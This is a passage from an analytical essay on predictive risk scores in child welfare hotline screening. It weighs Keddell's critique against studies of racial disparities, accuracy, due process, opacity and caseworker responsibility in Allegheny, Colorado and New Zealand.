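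The county then told the researchers that it used different data for its own analysis, partly because some of the identifiers in their files confused one child with another. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations with data that the county supplied. The corrected screen-in rates are:

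| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The hypothetical policy screens in every child with a score in the high band, 15 to 20. It would have investigated more children of both races, which alone could widen the gap in percentage points, but the ratio between their rates also rises, from about 1.2 under staff decisions to about 1.4. This supports Keddell's claim that the score is racially imbalanced. It also suggests that the imbalance does not necessarily affect families in full, because staff kept the gap almost the same as before the tool. According to Cheng and colleagues, they did this by weighing everything they knew about a report and allowing for the tool's limitations. They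 could have done so without aiming for racial balance.

The study's title slightly overstates its results. Workers' decisions were less racially unequal than the algorithm's would have been, but hardly less unequal than their own had been without it. The result also may not carry over to other settings. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of bail hearings in which judges who saw risk scores made more racially unequal decisions than the algorithm recommended, and more unequal decisions than judges had made before the algorithm was introduced.

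The new data also overturned the finding that the tool alone was more accurate than staff using it. In the first analysis, the tool alone made the right decision for 51.0% of children, and staff using it did so for 46.5%. In the second, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, because it judges staff by how well they predict later reports and removals, which is not what staff are trying to do. Accuracy still differed between Black and white children after the correction, by 13.6 percentage points for the tool alone and 5.8 for staff using it.

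Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also studied the Allegheny tool and report that it narrowed racial gaps. Vaithianathan led the team that built the tool, and Putnam-Hornstein was a member. Their involvement is a reason to want independent confirmation, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

### The second version

Those studies concern the first version of the tool. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) examined the second version, which sets a default decision for the highest and lowest scores. They compared the same pre-tool period with reports from October 2019 to October 2020. More than three years separated the two periods, and the pandemic began partway through the second, so the causal evidence is weaker than in the 2019 study.

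The unadjusted racial gap in investigations nearly doubled. Staff screened in 49.0% of Black children before the tool was introduced and 56.6% under its second version, while the rate for white children rose only from 42.2% to 43.2%. The evaluators still concluded that racial differences narrowed modestly, because they adjusted their main results for the risk score and other characteristics. After adjustment, the screen-in gap fell from 5.0 to 3.4 percentage points, a change that was not statistically significant.

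The investigation rates for the highest-scoring children help explain how both can be true. Before the tool, staff investigated 58.7% of the Black children and 51.6% of the white children whom the model would have put in the top group, after adjustment. Once the default was in place, the figures were 77.6% and 78.3%, so high-scoring families were investigated at nearly the same rate whatever their race. But if Black children get high scores more often, as they did under the first version, following the scores more closely will send investigators to more Black families. This is probably a large part of why the raw gap grew, although the mix of reports also changed between the periods.

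From Keddell's argument, one would expect this outcome, in which the scores are consistent but the racial disparity is wider among the families who get a visit. Whether it is unjust depends on whether the scores are right about those families, which returns to the earlier dispute over bias and need.

The racial gap in removals, the most serious intervention, shrank after the tool was introduced, even as the gap in investigations grew. In the raw figures for screened-in and screened-out reports combined, the share of Black children's cases in which a court removed the child within 180 days fell from 5.9% to 4.5%. For white children, it fell from 3.8% to 3.2%. It is hard to credit the tool with this, though. After adjustment, removals following a discretionary screen-in fell by a third, but something else was evidently reducing removals across the county, because they fell by as much following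 mandatory investigations, where the score plays no part in the screening decision.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

Random assignment avoids most of these difficulties, because changes in the law, a pandemic or a falling trend affect both groups alike. Grimon and Mills ran such a trial in Colorado (*Better Together?*, 2025). Staff had access to an algorithm's score for some reports but not others. In the February 2026 version of the paper, with a sample of 4,681, access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%.

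This is the best available answer to Keddell's charge of circularity, because a hospital admission does not depend on whether a caseworker chose to open a file. It is also better evidence that a score can help children than any of the Allegheny results. But it does not show that the score measures abuse accurately. Even where the score was poor, staff may have protected children better because it made them look at a report again.

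Grimon and Mills found that staff with access to the score investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, which reduced what the paper calls unwarranted disproportionality. They suggest that without a score, staff may judge a family partly by a stereotype of its group, and that a low score gives them something else to judge it by. If so, a model trained on skewed records can still correct some of the bias of the people who use it. Keddell does not allow for this possibility.

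But only 4% of the sample was Black, or fewer than 200 children across both arms of the trial. The gaps in harm between racial groups also narrowed, but not by a statistically significant amount. *Better Together?* calls for further work in places with different families and staff. About half of the children in Allegheny's discretionary reports are Black, so a finding based on so few Black children is weak evidence of what would happen there.

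### Equality of what?

The 2019 accuracy figures measure whether an investigation is as likely to lead to further action for a Black family as for a white one. Raw screen-in rates measure whether reported families of each race are investigated equally often, and Cheng and colleagues make the same comparison for staff decisions and for the score alone. The adjusted rates in the two Stanford evaluations measure whether similar families with similar scores are treated the same. The Colorado trial measures whether low-scoring children are treated equally across races, and it uses hospital admissions to measure whether children are equally protected from injury.

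An agency can gain on one measure of fairness and lose on another, as Allegheny apparently did when it began to treat high-scoring families alike. Keddell's complaint is that families whose children face the same actual danger may not be equally likely to be investigated. None of the Allegheny studies measures that. Injury data come closest, but so far they include too few Black children to settle the question.

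## Families' rights and social workers' responsibility

Keddell argues that child protection is a "law-like" process with serious consequences for people's lives, so people are entitled to decisions based on their own conduct. A risk score describes what happened to children in similar families. A decision that relies on the score therefore wrongs the family, even if the score is accurate. Keddell's objection would remain even if better injury data one day showed that children with the same score face the same danger, whatever their race.

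### Judging a family by its resemblance to others

The comparison with a legal process fits the removal of a child, which needs a judge's order, better than it fits the hotline. Hotline staff decide only whether to investigate, not whether a parent has done anything wrong. They need less evidence for that, just as a detective needs less to open an inquiry than a court needs to convict. But Keddell notes that families find unwarranted investigations stressful, intrusive and stigmatizing, so families still have a claim to be investigated only when there is some evidence about them in particular.

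Keddell's claim that a score rests on a family's resemblance to other families needs more qualification. Much of the information behind the score is the family's own history, such as earlier reports and placements. The weight given to each part of that history comes from data about other families, but interpreting any evidence depends on other cases. A doctor who worries about a bruise on a baby too young to crawl is relying on what doctors have learned from other babies. If generalizing from other people were wrong in itself, no investigator could draw conclusions from evidence.

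The argument is stronger where a score leaves out the family's present situation or counts facts about other people. In *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (2018), Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues acknowledge that the Allegheny tool does not use the allegation and can miss an acute incident. Keddell also warns of "networked bias", where parents score high because of relatives or neighbours.

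*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, drawn from transcripts of caseworkers' meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. One team thought a score was too high because it counted old allegations against a biological parent, although the child did not stay overnight with that parent and was living for the time being with a new step-parent. The team could discount the score because it was only advice. This supports letting staff consult a score as long as somebody considers the family's own circumstances before acting on it, which is a narrower rule than Keddell's.

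### Correlation and cause

Developers often say that their tools only predict and make no claim about causes. Keddell answers that an agency that intervenes in a family because of a high score is acting as if something about that family causes harm. She calls this an ecological fallacy, which usually means drawing a conclusion about an individual from figures about a group. For example, more reports of abuse in poor districts do not show that a particular poor family abuses its children.

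The term fits only loosely, because these models learn mainly from records of individual children rather than district averages. It is legitimate to infer that a child belongs to a group in which courts often order removal, but it is a mistake to treat this as a finding that the child's parents are dangerous.

An agency does not need to know what causes danger to decide where to look, since repeated reports may be a sign of danger without causing it. Causes matter more once the agency has to choose what to do. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that their models are not causal and cannot show whether an intervention would help. A caseworker cannot learn from a high score whether the parents need housing, drug treatment or nothing at all. Keddell cites a study by Emily Bosk in which child welfare workers complained that statistical tools penalized families for having more than three children,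 or children born close together, regardless of how those facts mattered in a particular home.

### One score, two uses

In Douglas County, a child with the top score of 20 had a 35% chance of being removed from home within two years, so about 65 of 100 such children would stay at home. Some of them might still be suffering abuse, since removal is only a proxy for it, but many would not be.

If the county used the score to offer home visits, the families of those 65 children could decline, though the offer might embarrass them and the county would have searched their records to make it. If the county used the score to start investigations, the same families would have to answer questions from an official with the power to seek their child's removal. The score is equally fallible in both cases, but Keddell's due process argument is weak against the offer and much stronger against an investigation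 based on the score alone, without the report that a hotline would have received.

Using a risk score to offer families help is harmless only if the score is used for nothing else. Allegheny County planned a separate model for Hello Baby, its support programme for families with newborns. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020), the county asked two outside reviewers to examine the plans. One of the reviews, Veale's *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families* (2019), has a chapter on "function creep", the spread of a system to purposes beyond its original one. If investigators could later see a family's score, for example, it would no longer be just a way of offering help.

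### Consent and false positives

The fullest ethical defence of the Allegheny tool comes from Tim Dare, who had earlier reviewed New Zealand's model, and Eileen Gambrill, an American social work scholar. In *Ethical Analysis* (2017), a review for the county, they judged the tool ethically appropriate if the county followed their recommendations. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed with them in its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017).

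Dare and Gambrill concede that meaningful consent for this use of data is difficult, perhaps impossible, to obtain. They argue that a call to the hotline gives at least some reason to look into a family, which the birth of a child does not, and that scoring only reported families exposes fewer people. They add that if screeners could already look up the same records, the tool is a better way of doing what the county was already allowed to do.

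Keddell argues that extreme harm is rare, false positives are common, and most reports in most countries end without anyone finding harm. She thinks people whose data the state uses without their consent have an especially strong right to challenge and correct the result.

The argument from existing access is weaker than it seems because, as Chouldechova and colleagues note, a full check on everyone named in a call could take hours. Families had some privacy because staff lacked the time to look. To build and test their models, the developers also needed 46,503 records of other children whom staff had screened in. A call about one family does not justify using another family's records. This use may be a small intrusion, since fitting a model to old records does not lead to visits to those families, but it needs a separate justification.

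Dare and Gambrill argue that screeners will produce false positives with or without a tool, so the ethical question is whether the tool leads to fewer. They find it hard to imagine an ethical argument against using the most accurate tool available.

A county has to answer the phone with or without the tool, so it should certainly make that comparison. But Dare and Gambrill treated the tool's greater accuracy as settled. Keddell points out that people are sometimes more accurate, especially when decisions are complex. Chouldechova and colleagues later disclosed that the published figures overstated the accuracy of the first Allegheny model, because the developers had allowed siblings from the same report into both the data used to fit the model and the data used to test it. After they corrected this, they set a close copy of the model to flag the riskiest quarter of cases. It flagged 54% of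 the children who were later placed outside the home and wrongly flagged 20% of the others. Chouldechova and colleagues say that finding the error earlier would not have changed the decision to use the tool.

Dare and Gambrill also respond to the worry about racially skewed data. They argue that a skewed policing model merely leads police to stop more young Black men, whereas a high score in child protection leads to a home visit, where a professional can find out the real risk and offer help. This argument depends on what the visit is like. Dare and Gambrill themselves call for supportive intervention, effective services and enough money to pay for them. If investigations are as punishing as Keddell describes, their defence of the tool is much weaker by their own standards.

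### The comparison with human judgement

The main objection to Keddell's argument for individual treatment is that people generalize from groups too. A screener who expects trouble because of a postcode is relying on a much smaller sample than any model. Economists call this kind of generalizing statistical discrimination. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that a predictive model is a formal version of it, though one that uses hundreds of facts about a case instead of the few easiest to see.

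Keddell grants the point, and adds that social work has a history of control as well as care. But she argues that an algorithm makes matters worse, because it gives a biased judgement the appearance of science and makes the judgement harder to explain, and so harder to contest.

That is only partly right, because a hunch is also hard to contest when a parent cannot find out what lay behind it. Hunches also depend on who is on duty. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior workers at one child abuse hotline were far more likely than junior ones to screen in reports with the same score. A lawyer could in principle do more with a number and a formula than with a hunch, and *Better Decisions for Children with “Big Data”* argues that such tools could make decisions more transparent if parents and their advisers could use them too.

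Agencies and companies have often kept details of their tools secret. Keddell reports that Allegheny County, which was more open than most, declined to publish the weights of its variables. In Britain, the authorities largely refused a freedom of information request about the predictors in a tool made by Xantura, citing commercial sensitivity. Keddell is right that these scores have been hard to contest, but much of the difficulty comes from secrecy, which a government could end.

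### Two kinds of opacity

A family may get no explanation because nobody can interpret the model, or because nobody tells the family its score. Keddell's criticism covers both, but the two problems need different remedies.

Douglas County's model is a lasso regression, a method that shrinks the weights of weak predictors towards zero. An analyst can therefore see which of its 460 predictors matter and by how much. Allegheny's first model was also a regression, with 71 variables. When the developers rebuilt it, they tried methods that combine hundreds of decision trees. The best of these raised the area under the curve from 0.74 to 0.80, but nobody can read such a model as a formula. Keddell's complaint about uninterpretable tools therefore applies to only some models.

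A readable formula is of little use if the people using the score have not read it. The Douglas County caseworkers had three hours of training, but some admitted they had not read the materials or did not know which records the score used. They expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the model did not use criminal records. They also consulted the score in a staff meeting, where parents could not correct them.

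Showing families their scores would help them discover errors, but it conflicts with advice meant to protect them. Dare and Gambrill told the county to give scores only to trained staff who needed them, because a high score can stigmatize a family.

Keddell also discusses the "right to reasonable inference" proposed by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study the law and ethics of data. European data protection law, as Keddell reads it, gives people a right to an explanation of how a system reached its conclusion. Wachter and Mittelstadt would also require the conclusion to follow reasonably from the data. Keddell thinks an inference of high risk may often fail this test.

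A score of 20 in Douglas County is good evidence that a child is more likely than most to be placed outside the home, but poor evidence that the parents are abusive. Even the first inference can go wrong. When Chouldechova and colleagues tested their copy of Allegheny's first model on children whom staff had screened in, 50% of the Black children who scored 20 were later placed outside the home, compared with 30% of the white children. Staff therefore could not reasonably have attached a single probability to that score.

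Parents could raise such problems earlier if they helped to design the tools. Keddell suggests citizens' panels, and suspects that agencies exclude parents because they see parents as possible abusers. Chouldechova and colleagues report that the researchers and county leaders in Allegheny met several times with community groups and with families in the system. By the developers' own assessment, the community strongly accepted the project. Such meetings let parents be heard but do not necessarily give them any power over what the tool predicts or when staff may use it.

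### Who takes the blame

Keddell worries about social workers as well as families. She borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems. Elish argues that a person who had little control over an automated system may absorb the blame when it fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

In one Douglas County meeting, caseworkers considered a report of possible neglect with a score of 19. They screened it out because they had heard no claim that the boy was malnourished, he had soap to wash with, and he had eventually got home from school that day. If a child in such a case were later seriously injured, an inquiry would find that a worker had disregarded a score of 19. People could easily forget that most children with scores that high stay at home, so the decision could have been reasonable despite the injury.

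That would be unfair to the worker, but it is not quite what Elish means by a crumple zone, because the worker controlled the decision. Keddell treats it separately, as excessive blame for failing to follow the score. A clearer crumple zone would arise if the tool had wrongly given the family a 2 and the worker had relied on it, because the worker would then have to answer for an error that was very hard to detect. Experience may not help much. At the hotline where senior workers screened in more reports, a technical fault made some scores wrong, and *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found no evidence that experienced workers compensated for the errors any better.

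The law can add to the pressure on social workers. In New Zealand, whatever the software suggests, a social worker must "form a belief" that a child needs care or protection before legal proceedings can begin.

### What staff do with a score

How much this matters depends on whether staff follow the scores. Keddell's first evidence comes from New Zealand's intake project, where she says staff were 60% accurate in estimating future harm and the tool 66%. The figures come from Rea and Erasmus, who used the records of children reported in the first half of 2014. They counted a child as a genuine concern if the agency intervened further or someone reported the child again within two years, which is a proxy for harm and not a measure of it. The figures do not come from the trial that followed.

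The trial was a simulation in which social workers read case summaries, made a decision, then saw a "Background Risk Indicator" and could change their minds. They changed about 15% of their decisions. Roughly three quarters of the workers changed at least one decision, but only 13% changed four or more. Nobody dismissed a serious allegation because the indicator was low. The workers had disagreed with one another about the same cases before they saw the indicator, and seeing it did not reduce the disagreement.

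Some participants thought that the tool dwelt on risk, relied on poor data and ignored cultural differences. Keddell calls them "a significant minority", while Rea and Erasmus write of "a small number". One complaint she quotes is that some information had entered the database unverified, which is a serious problem however few people mentioned it.

Keddell writes that a quarter of practitioners in Allegheny chose to override the tool. This misreads Chouldechova and colleagues, who counted decisions rather than people. Supervisors overrode nearly one in four of the "mandatory" screen-ins, the cases with scores of 18 or more. Only supervisors were allowed to override these, and some did so more often than others.

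Supervisors used their own judgment rather than obeying the tool blindly, and so did staff across the rest of the scale. Staff screened in more than a quarter of reports at every score, and their decisions followed the score much less closely than their own ratings of risk and safety, which they had entered before seeing it. But Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that some overrides happened because the county had not properly fitted the tool into its handling of calls from a new state hotline, rather than because anyone had considered the score and disagreed with it.

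The Colorado transcripts show most closely how staff reason about a score. Eiermann and colleagues covered 207 reports, some of which the county had randomly assigned to teams with access to the tool. The teams discussed each report before looking at the score. If it matched their view, they moved on. They found middling scores useless, and one caseworker said of a 12, "I don't know what that means." If a score conflicted with their view, they usually explained it away, often by saying that it gave too much weight to the past. A high score changed a decision only twice. The scores had no statistically significant association with the teams' decisions, though the sample was small.

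These caseworkers clearly did not see the score as beyond question, which counts against Keddell's fear that staff will treat it as objective science. But they worked in one county, soon after the tool was introduced, and knew researchers were recording them. They had also made up their minds before they saw the score.

Staff elsewhere have responded more to risk scores. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) report a randomized study of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors received the score alongside the case records, more of the highest-risk children went into foster care or received services, while little changed for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities. The fall in injuries in *Better Together?* suggests that modest changes in decisions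 can matter too. A score can therefore affect which children are removed from home even when staff keep their discretion.

There are some signs that fear of blame affects how social workers use risk scores. New Zealand's social workers responded slightly more to high scores than to low ones. In a larger trial of the Douglas County tool, caseworkers with access to scores became slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases, and Eiermann and colleagues suggest that they may have worried about missing a child in danger. In one of the recorded meetings, a team feared that a supervisor would reverse its decision "because of the score". But a worker who only wanted to protect children might behave the same way. To find out whether moral crumple zones exist in child protection, researchers would have to look at inquiries held after children were hurt and compare the treatment of workers who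 followed the score with that of workers who overrode it.
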